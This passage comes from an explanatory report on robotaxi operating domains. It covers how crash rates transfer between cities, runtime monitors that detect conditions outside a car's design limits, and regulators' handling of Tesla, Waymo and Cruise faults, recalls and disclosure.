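The weight Z rises towards 1 as the city's own record grows. Jang calculated a Z of 0.46 for Phoenix, so even after an estimated 47 million miles, the city's own record counted slightly less than the average. The resulting estimate for Phoenix is 0.46 × 2.90 + 0.54 × 5.59, or about 4.4 crashes per million miles. For Austin, Z was only 0.12. Models that combined the cities in a similar way predicted a held-out city far better than a single rate did.

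Jang then tried to improve the predictions by giving more weight to similar cities. A neural network learned a similarity score from maps, census data and records of fatal crashes, where 1 means two places are identical. Boston and San Francisco scored 0.87. Denver scored 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix. The inputs covered roads, junctions, population and how people commute, but not snow. Denver's similarity to these two Sun Belt cities may therefore be a fair description of its street grid in summer, but it doesn't account for winter conditions.

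The model predicted about one crash per million miles for Denver, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.9. This is surprisingly low, since the safest of the four cities used to make the prediction had 2.9. The model estimates a separate effect for each software version, and the formula for new cities apparently leaves that effect out. Including the effect of the version that nearly all the cars used would raise the central estimate to about six. A regulator who read only the published interval would expect far fewer crashes than the data support.

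The similarity score also did not clearly improve on treating all cities alike, though four cities are too few for a fair test. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity, if the score is right. Waymo now has 13 operating areas, so such a test may soon be feasible. It would still provide little evidence about winter, because most of those areas are warm.

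Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a new place from the effect of local drivers. *CORAL* (2026) trained a driving system in one simulated town and tested it there and in seven unfamiliar towns, with 100 short trips in each. There was no other traffic, so the system only had to avoid fixed obstacles and stay on its route. The share of trips that ended in a collision ranged from 1% to 25%. A company that judged the new towns by route-keeping alone would have ranked them wrongly. The car completed 94% of its trips in the town with the third-highest off-route rate, but just 83% in another town where that rate was only 0.31%. *CORAL* is a small research system with one training town, so its failures do not predict Waymo's, but they show that a good average across new places can hide poor results in one of them.

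*Ozone* (2026) found a milder loss with software that analyses traffic but does not drive. Its model learned from two cities to classify dangerous encounters between road users. It scored 0.83 in a third city, compared with 0.91 in cities it had learned from, where 1 is a perfect score. *Ozone* describes this as a transfer efficiency of 91%, but the shortfall from a perfect score, which is usually more important for safety, almost doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17.

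In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, Waymo says it compares the car's performance in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local features, and adjusts the software where necessary. It says these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". That is plausible, since each city adds to the training data, but all five cities are warm. Waymo could support the claim by publishing how many adjustments each city needed. That count would still omit problems that validation missed and that appeared later in service, such as its cars' failures to stop for school buses in Austin.

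### Listing the differences between two domains

Choosing φ or a measure of distance requires knowing how the old and new domains differ. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that researchers there found neither an established method for describing operating domains in a form safety engineers can use nor guidance on how much detail a description should contain.

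The institute's approach builds on German researchers' six-layer model for describing traffic. For the desert taxi's first winter, the layers might look like this.

| Layer | What changes in the northern city |
|---|---|
| Road and markings | Snow covers lane lines and kerbs |
| Roadside structures | Drifts bury barriers and hydrants |
| Temporary changes | Ploughed snow blocks part of a lane |
| Moving objects | Snowploughs, children on sledges |
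| Weather and light | Ice, falling snow, low winter sun |
| Digital information | Snow-emergency parking bans |

Some differences between old and new conditions are only in name, so Fraunhofer IESE groups specific things under shared concepts such as "humans at risk". Warehouse workers and pedestrians both fit this concept, so if a company moves a driverless transporter from a warehouse to a public road, engineers can check which safety requirements for the workers also apply to pedestrians. For the taxi, a child on a sledge is also a human at risk, but the child may slide into the road lying down and move faster than a child can run.

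Engineers then link each element of the environment to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. When the domain changes, a program follows the links and lists every hazard and requirement to recheck. Ice, for instance, would add the requirement that the taxi can stop before a pedestrian in its lane, because stopping distance depends on grip. Ice would not add the requirement to give way at a crossing, but falling snow might, if it kept the cameras from detecting the person.

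This makes partial reuse more practical. An assessor could accept dry-road evidence about right of way, require new evidence about braking, and ask for a mix of old and new evidence about detection. That is easier to defend than a single value of φ for the whole city, which would average over parts of the driving task that snow hardly affects and parts that it changes completely.

However, the program can follow only the links that engineers have made. If nobody recorded that the people in the taxi's desert pedestrian tests had bare heads and light clothes, the analysis would still list those tests as valid evidence, even though pedestrians in the northern city wear hoods and long coats.

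## Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

Engineers can compare two domains before an expansion, but once the taxi carries passengers, it has to detect when conditions have passed its limits. A narrow domain protects people only if the taxi stays inside it, so official approval of a domain does little to protect them without this detection. Expanding before safety is certified depends on detection even more, because a taxi that reliably stops when it cannot cope does less harm if the expansion was a mistake.

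### From a cloudburst to a safe stop

The desert taxi is allowed to drive in light rain, so its developer has to define light rain with a number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets such limits for an automated parking system, classing rain as light below 2.5 mm an hour and heavy from 7.7 mm an hour.

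Suppose a cloudburst of 40 mm an hour begins while the taxi is driving at 45 mph. If the taxi's rain sensor reports the average over the last ten minutes, the reading takes about 38 seconds to pass the limit of 2.5 mm an hour, and by then the taxi has driven nearly half a mile. A one-minute average would pass the limit in about four seconds, but spray from a passing lorry could also push it over the limit.

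Next, the taxi compares the reading with its limit. A single limit for rain is crude, because rain that is harmless at 20 mph may be dangerous at 45. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits with rules, learned by a program from simulated trips, that combine rain with speed, fog, light and the angle of the sun. Some of the rules in their example conflict. At 60 km/h in 10 mm of rain an hour, with the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts the car inside its domain and another puts it outside. Engineers would have to find and resolve such conflicts before a car relied on the rules.

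The taxi then has to decide whether to continue. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* examines this step for a car following another on a motorway. The distance it must keep depends on both cars' speeds, its response time and how hard each can brake. If both cars travel at speed v, a simple version is

gap = v × t + v² / (2b) − v² / (2f),

where t is the response time, b is how hard the following car can brake and f is how hard the car in front might brake. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, a taxi that responds in half a second needs a gap of 10 metres on a dry road if both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If rain cuts the taxi's braking to 5 m/s² and the other car's to 6, the taxi needs about 17 metres. It was at a safe distance a moment ago and is now too close, although nobody has made a mistake.

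The taxi could drop back gently in about four seconds. If the car in front braked hard before then, the taxi would need to brake at 6 m/s² to avoid a collision but could brake at only 5. The Fraunhofer researchers therefore set two thresholds that the taxi uses to decide whether to drive on or begin a manoeuvre that ends in a stop. One is for the braking it still has available, and the other is for the time it needs to become safe again. Both thresholds depend on an estimate of grip, which the taxi can hardly measure without braking.

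Finally, the taxi has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. If the nearest side street is a quarter of a mile away and the taxi slows to 20 mph, it will drive for another 45 seconds in rain beyond its limit. The developer therefore needs evidence that the taxi can drive safely slightly outside its domain, and has to set the limit well before the point where driving becomes dangerous.

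Small failure rates add up over the four steps. If each step worked 95% of the time and failed independently of the others, the taxi would reach a safe stop in only 81% of cloudbursts.

### Staying inside in the first place

A developer can also prevent many exits from the domain, so that the car doesn't have to detect them. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* presents generic strategies for this and groups operating conditions into use cases, so that one strategy can cover several conditions. For instance, running a shuttle only by day on one fixed route is nearly enough to keep it within its permitted roads and hours.

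Which strategy works depends on how fast a condition can change and whether anyone can know it beforehand. Location is the easiest condition to enforce, because the route planner can reject any trip that leaves the permitted area. Operating hours are nearly as easy. If the taxi must stop operating at 10 p.m., the booking system can reject a 40-minute trip at 9:30.

Pausing service before bad weather arrives, as Waymo did in the Bay Area ahead of the November 2026 storms, requires a forecast, and forecasts are sometimes wrong. If forecasts missed one cloudburst in ten and the taxi's own sensors missed one in twenty, the taxi would drive on through one in 200, provided the two kinds of failure were independent. That is plausible if the forecast comes from weather radar and the taxi relies on its own sensors.

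A wider domain can reduce the number of exits. A taxi limited to dry weather leaves its domain whenever a shower starts, while one that can drive safely in heavy rain seldom does. This is a good reason to expand the domain when evidence from wet roads supports it. Deleting the rain limit without that evidence would also end the recorded exits, but the taxi would still be driving in rain that it hasn't been shown to handle safely.

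### Conditions nobody listed

Engineers can set limits for conditions they anticipate, such as rainfall, speed and location. But the first storm after months of drought can bring other dangers to a desert street while rainfall is still below the limit. Water lifts oil from the road surface, traffic lights reflect in puddles, and a flooded underpass can look like smooth, dark tarmac. To catch such cases without listing each danger in advance, engineers can add a monitor that checks whether the inputs resemble the training data.

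The simplest monitor uses the network's own output. If the network usually gives its top answer a probability of 99% and now gives it 55%, the monitor raises an alarm. But the network can only divide its probability among the answers it was trained to give, so it may classify the flooded underpass as "clear road" with a probability of 98%, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. On a dry street, five networks might put the car ahead at 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 metres. In heavy spray they might give 14, 31, 20, 42 and 17, and the disagreement is a warning. However, all five learned from the same dry streets, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

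A monitor can instead measure how far a new input is from the training data, as the German Aerospace Center's anchor-point method does for simple flight data. In tests, that method rarely accepted conditions it should have rejected, but it rejected many valid ones. This approach is harder to use with camera images because they contain millions of values, and the size of a change in an image doesn't reliably show how dangerous the change is. A bus with an unfamiliar advertisement may be far from the training data but harmless, while a thin layer of ice can be dangerous even though it changes very few pixels.

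The method of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combines the network's uncertainty with measurements of the surroundings. Engineers start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes to measurable conditions such as fog, low light or a wet surface. They then build a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on the others. As the car drives, it feeds current measurements into this model, which calculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly.

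Suppose, as a simplified example, that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in light rain and 8% in heavy rain. If the sensors indicate a 70% chance that the rain is heavy, the expected miss rate is 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 1% = 5.9%. A taxi with a limit of 3% would slow down or stop, even though the detector might report high confidence. The method also calculates how uncertain the estimate is, so a cautious developer can require a wider margin when the 8% figure comes from only a few trips in heavy rain. But the model accounts only for the conditions that engineers built into it. If they left out oil on a wet road, the car would still depend on the network's own uncertainty in that case.

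All of these monitors need a threshold for raising the alarm. The table shows two threshold settings for an invented monitor over 100,000 minutes of driving, of which 100 are truly unfamiliar.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar minutes detected** | 95 | 60 |
| **Unfamiliar minutes missed** | 5 | 40 |
| **False alarms** | 999 | 10 |
| **Share of alarms that are false** | 91% | 14% |

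The sensitive setting raises a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary minutes, but nearly all minutes are ordinary, so the taxi would stop needlessly about once every 100 minutes. Passengers would complain, and each stop carries risks. The less sensitive setting would make needless stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate, but it would miss eight times as many dangerous minutes. An official therefore needs to know how often a company's monitor raises false alarms, as well as how many unfamiliar scenes it detects.

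The detection rate is also hard to measure, because testers can't collect examples of conditions they haven't thought of. They use substitutes, such as leaving all snowy images out of the training data and checking whether the monitor flags them. A monitor that catches 95% of snowy images may catch far fewer scenes of smoke or flooding. Its score is most useful for conditions that engineers have already thought of and could have written a limit for.

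### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's driver-assistance software detects that its cameras are working badly. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and its earlier beta version, but not Tesla's driverless taxis. With both versions, a person must watch the road and remains responsible.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added a "degradation detection system" to warn the driver when poor visibility affects the cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, one crash killed a pedestrian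 and another injured someone.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes failures at the first step of the chain. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a monitor relies on the same cameras as the driving software, glare can disable both.

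The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or which cars had it. NHTSA had concerns about the updated version too, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

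The detector's failure rate cannot be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because that count omits every time the detector worked. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the count may also be too low. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how often the detector produced true and false positives and negatives, where Tesla set its thresholds, how long the system took to recognise a problem and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. The request excludes conditions that a car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove, although in a cloudburst the road may stay slippery even if the wipers restore the view.

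In the letter, NHTSA also asks how Tesla balanced false alarms against missed dangers. In 2024 Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any studies of the effect on safety. It also asks whether the system missed more real problems after updates that reduced needless braking in poor visibility.

With supervised software, the driver bears much of the responsibility for staying inside the domain. In its first letter to Tesla in this investigation, NHTSA suggested that drivers in these crashes may not have known they had this responsibility. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes public statements that could add to the confusion, including Tesla's claim that the software "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes that claim has little reason to take over when fog sets in.

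Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests. The case still appeared to be open in early December, with no recall announced. According to Jalopnik, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

A driverless taxi with the same weakness would have nobody on board to take over, so its detector would have to work better than one that supports a driver. The findings apply less directly to cars that also have radar or laser sensors, which may detect a vehicle that glare hides from the cameras.

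### The Safety Board's advice

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had given advice on this problem years earlier. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S collided with an articulated lorry in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, so this too was supervised driving. Fortune (2017) reported that the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed".

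In September 2017 the Board recommended that carmakers add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* describes a letter from the Board's next chair, Jennifer Homendy, which said that five other carmakers had replied with their plans but Tesla had not officially responded four years later. Tesla changed Autopilot after the crash. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, the new version warned drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel and adjusted the timing to the road. Earlier warnings may keep a driver attentive, but they do not stop the system from operating on unsuitable roads.

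NHTSA (2020) declined to develop the verification method, telling the Board that the goal was "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology. The conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and the systems on the market differed widely and changed with software updates. A safeguard could also interfere with testing, because if a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot switch it on at a test track to see how it handles speed or difficult situations. The agency added that these systems rely on an attentive driver to manage the conditions.

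These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover every system and condition, but weaker reasons for verifying nothing. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a system switches on outside its mapped area or above its top speed, even if fog remains too hard to test. The argument about an attentive driver also does not apply to a driverless taxi. In NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), which dealt with automated driving systems, the Board again asked for better oversight of systems that may operate outside their domain. In 2026, NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation that would include maximum speeds based on what each system can do.

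### When stopping is dangerous

Even if the monitor works perfectly, the car can cause a crash by responding with a stop in the wrong place. At 70 mph, a driver who notices a stationary car 100 metres ahead has a little over three seconds before hitting it.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford driving at about 75 mph with its driver-assistance system on hit a car stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the other car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars in the left lane, killing the drivers of both. Neither Ford braked. In each case, the vehicle ahead had swerved moments before to avoid what the Ford then hit. The stationary cars were not self-driving, but a driverless taxi that stopped in the same lanes would have been in the same danger.

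Two supervised Teslas may be closer examples. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes how they stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles struck both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla removed the software version, the operating area and its account of the crashes from the public reports as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars or, if it did, whether a limit on its domain was the reason.

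The right response depends on the road. On a quiet street, the desert taxi can pull over and wait for the cloudburst to pass. On a motorway with no hard shoulder, driving slowly to the next exit may be safer than stopping, even though the taxi is already outside its domain. A developer that adds motorways therefore needs evidence about how the car drives when its sensors are partly obscured, as well as when everything works.

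Stops are also more dangerous when many cars make them together. Random false alarms stop single taxis in scattered places, but a storm that exceeds the rain limit across a whole city stops every taxi within minutes, because they all have the same limit. Stationary taxis can then block buses and ambulances, as San Diego's transit agency feared after the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. An operator can reduce the problem by refusing new trips when a storm is forecast and sending empty cars to car parks before it arrives. If a cloudburst was not forecast, the operator could let the taxis drive to the nearest side street at 10 mph, but only if it has tested them at that speed in rain heavier than their domain allows.

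## Whether mistakes can be contained after an expansion

Even a careful developer will sometimes expand a taxi's operating domain too far, and the taxi may not detect the problem. People then have to find and correct the fault. Expanding the domain on the assumption that it is safe is defensible only if they can do this before the fault hurts many people, which depends on the size of the fleet as well as the skill of the engineers.

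### How long a fault stays on the road

Suppose the desert taxi company opens in the northern city with a fault that causes one crash every 5 million miles. Its fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and its engineers need three crashes to recognise a pattern. On average, the third crash comes after 15 million miles, or 7.5 weeks. If the repair takes four more weeks and the taxis keep driving, the fault causes another 1.6 crashes on average.

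A fleet ten times as large has its third crash within about five days, but it has 16 more during the repair. The expected total is

k + M × T / d,

where k is the number of crashes that engineers need to notice the fault, M is the fleet's weekly mileage, T is the length of the repair in weeks, and d is the average distance between crashes.

| | 2 million miles a week | 20 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
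| **Time to third crash** | 7.5 weeks | 5 days |
| **Crashes during a four-week repair** | 1.6 | 16 |
| **Total crashes** | 4.6 | 19 |
| **Total if the taxis avoid the danger from one day after the third crash** | 3.1 | 3.6 |

A company with a larger fleet therefore learns in less time, as supporters of expanding first say, but not from fewer crashes. Nearly all the extra harm from a larger fleet comes during the repair, and the company can avoid most of it by withdrawing quickly. If it knows the crashes happen on ice, it can take its taxis off icy streets within a day and then repair the software without hurrying.

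Real crashes would not arrive so regularly. By chance, one in 20 of the smaller fleets would drive for nearly 16 weeks before the third crash. Engineers would also have to distinguish these three crashes from those with other causes. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about ten others in the same 15 million miles. Three skids on ice would stand out, but engineers might miss a hidden cause shared by three crashes that looked different.

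This arithmetic is a reason to cap the fleet after an expansion. Waymo's safety board can already impose such a cap on the company's releases. Suppose a company wants at most one more crash during a four-week repair, and the worst fault it considers plausible causes one crash per million miles. It should drive no more than 250,000 miles a week in the new conditions. But a fleet that small would take more than a year to have three crashes from the fault in the earlier example. The company therefore has to raise the cap in steps, and it should expect each step to reveal rarer faults.

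### Repairs that failed

The calculation assumes that the first repair works. If each repair has an even chance of failing, and engineers need three more crashes to discover each failure, the expected total doubles to about 9 crashes for the smaller fleet and 38 for the larger one. Two of Waymo's recalls show that a repair can fail. In a software recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually corrects it with an update.

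The first concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking this rule, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

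NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta. Waymo told the agency that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, and it filed the recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. In November 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

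The repair may still have helped. The fleet grew after the update, and schools had begun to look for violations, so incidents could have risen even if each car passed fewer buses. Outsiders cannot check this because the total is redacted in the public version of NHTSA's filing. But some cars did not stay stopped after the update, although Waymo had said they would.

The second failure was on motorways. The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*) and came after some drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). After motorway rides resumed, the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to company recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls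 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California imposed its motorway ban two days later.

Waymo's new recall over closed lanes covers its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had no final repair when Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November, so for now it is keeping the cars off motorways. A second recall on the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. Waymo had corrected that fault before it filed the recall.

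In one sense the company and the state contained the fault, because they acted before a car hit a road worker. Faults will become harder to contain as the fleet grows. Waymo reportedly plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car drove as far as it does now, a fault would cause five times as many crashes for each week it took to fix.

### When every car needs help at once

Some failures appear only when many cars have the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, so many cars asked at the same time that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo suspended service that evening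 and resumed the next day.

This kind of queue grows quickly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20 a minute. If taxis normally send five requests a minute, nobody waits long. If an outage raises that to 40, the queue grows by 20 taxis every minute, and after ten minutes 200 taxis are standing at junctions. A test fleet of ten taxis would never reveal this weakness, because there would be a worker for every taxi.

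Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the cars could evidently handle the situation. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it planned to send the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. That would shorten the queue in the next outage, but it would also remove some human checks from an unusual situation.

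California's 2026 rules give emergency services some control over a stalled or badly placed fleet. An official can mark an area as closed, and the company must tell its cars within two minutes to leave or avoid it. Since July, companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and have remote staff who can immobilise a car or let an official move it. The two-minute rule would help clear streets around a fire, but it does little about a car that cannot move. Somebody has to get to that car or contact its remote staff, and a citywide failure could keep both the people on the street and the remote staff busy.

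### The end of Cruise

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. The California DMV issued both companies permits for paid service on the same day (California DMV, 2021). From 2022, the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in part of the city late at night. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted to let both companies charge for such rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars obstructed firefighters.

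A week later, a Cruise taxi with a passenger aboard collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

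The technical fault was that the car misclassified the collision and then made a manoeuvre that would have been sensible after a minor bump. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Waiting for three such crashes might have taken 30 to 300 million miles of driving. When faults are this rare and this harmful, engineers have to learn from one crash. Within about five weeks, Cruise had recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a similar collision.

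It is also hard to blame the August expansion for the crash, because Cruise already had permission to give passengers free driverless rides throughout the city.

Cruise's disclosure failures began the next day, when it showed officials a video of the crash. The DMV later said that the version it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. In January 2024, lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to show the full video but that internet problems had probably interfered. They also found that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

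On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise never returned to driverless public service. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition. The withheld information was therefore probably one of several causes of the company's end.

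Cruise's taxis kept driving for three weeks after the crash with a fault that the company's engineers knew about and the state did not fully understand. Expanding before safety is certified depends on outsiders being able to step in when a company is slow to act. They cannot step in in time if the company chooses which part of a crash to tell them about.

### Shrinking a domain without closing the service

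California can now formally order the kind of partial reduction that it had to request from Cruise in August 2023. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department restrict a permit when a problem does not call for a full suspension. The department can cut the number of cars in an area, remove areas, road types or weather conditions from the operating domain, shorten the hours, or require a person in each car. Its April 2026 announcement also lists speed limits among its powers.

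The department can impose such a restriction at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company submits data showing how it has corrected the problem. The rules set no deadline for the department's decision.

The motorway ban on Waymo is one such restriction and covers both driverless testing and passenger service, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

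Officials who can restrict part of a service, instead of only suspending all of it, can justify acting on weaker evidence. In an invented example, a fleet prevents ten injuries a month compared with human drivers, one of them on motorways, and officials suspect a motorway fault that would injure eight people a month. Suspending the whole service would do more harm than good even if the fault were certain, because it would give up ten prevented injuries to avoid eight. Closing only the motorways would give up one prevented injury, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above one in eight.

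These powers let a cautious regulator approve an expansion with less anxiety, because it can later withdraw permission for a single road type or kind of weather. A bolder regulator, which allows an expansion on little evidence, needs them even more because it relies on correcting mistakes early. Texas's slower suspension procedure is better suited to a long dispute than to an immediate danger, such as a car driving into roadworks.

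Partial restrictions may also make companies more honest. A company that expects to lose its whole service over one fault has a strong reason to downplay it. California can now respond to an honestly reported problem with a narrow restriction, while misrepresentation about safety remains a ground for immediate suspension. But the rules also let the department immediately suspend any car with an open recall of its driving system. Waymo's recall for closed lanes covers all its cars, so the department could apparently have stopped the whole Californian fleet. The department did not restrict the city service, but a company that trusts it less might hesitate to file a recall, even though federal law requires companies to report safety defects.

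Lifting a restriction raises the same problem of proof as the original expansion. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. If the incidents were independent, the same fleet would have to drive for about 11 days without an incident to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. A supervised test fleet that drove a tenth as many motorway miles would need 109 days on the same assumption, and longer in practice because some of the incidents came in groups. Engineers can shorten the testing by sending cars to construction zones, provided the zones vary as much as those the taxis would meet in service.

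### Federal inquiries into Tesla's taxis

Federal regulators are also checking parts of Tesla's driverless service after its launch. NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification of an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, including how far the company relied on its own judgment that some safety standards do not apply to them. Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, instead petitioned the agency and received approval in July, according to Stan (2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

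*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. The audit mainly concerns compliance with vehicle standards, so a favourable result would not show that the software drives well. If the audit found that the car did not comply, Tesla would already have taken it to several cities and might have to modify or withdraw many more vehicles than it started with.

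The other inquiry concerns driving. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's taxis exceed the lower speed limits that apply in school zones at certain times. The agency opened a review on 9 October, again covering about 1,000 cars (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists four reports and no crashes. By 13 October, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Neither inquiry appears to have ended by early December.

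Four reports are too few to show how often the cars speed. Tesla could probably measure this by comparing its cars' recorded speeds with each school's limit during the hours when that limit applies. The absence of crashes is little reassurance, because a car going 30 mph in a 20 mph zone needs more than twice the braking distance it would need at the limit. If regulators waited for crashes to prove this fault, children would be among the most likely victims.

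### What outsiders can detect

Companies must report the most serious crashes to the federal government within five days, but federal rules do not require them to report near misses, traffic violations or stalled cars. A taxi that enters a closed lane or passes a school bus without hitting anything does not appear in the federal crash data. Outsiders learned of many of these incidents from videos and school districts, so the company could be the only one to notice a similar fault on a quiet road at night.

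California DMV collects more from companies with permits for driverless service.

| What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Same as under the federal rules |
| Immobilised cars | Every quarter |
| Miles driven autonomously | Every quarter |
| Police notices of traffic violations | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as urgent |

The police notices, which began in July 2026, fill part of the gap, but only when an officer sees the violation. The department can also demand details after a credible report from the public, including one posted on a public platform, so a passer-by's video can start an official inquiry.

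Quarterly reports are slow compared with the spread of a fault. If cars began to stall in a new kind of situation on 1 October, the company would not have to report it until 31 December. In those 13 weeks, the smaller fleet in the first example would drive 26 million miles, and its fault would cause about five crashes. Officials can ask for the data sooner, but only if something else has alerted them.

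Reports of near misses would help most. Suppose the fault in that example caused 20 hard-braking events for every crash. The smaller fleet would then have its third hard-braking event in less than three days and its third crash after 7.5 weeks. California requires applicants for a first permit to list hard-braking events from the previous 12 months, but it does not require regular reports of them once the service is running.

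A rule that required such reports would have to define the events precisely. If each company set its own threshold for hard braking, a company that logged every sharp stop would look more dangerous than one that logged only the hardest ones. Even then, a low count would mean little without the number of miles driven in the same conditions, and California's quarterly mileage reports do not separate miles by weather or road type.
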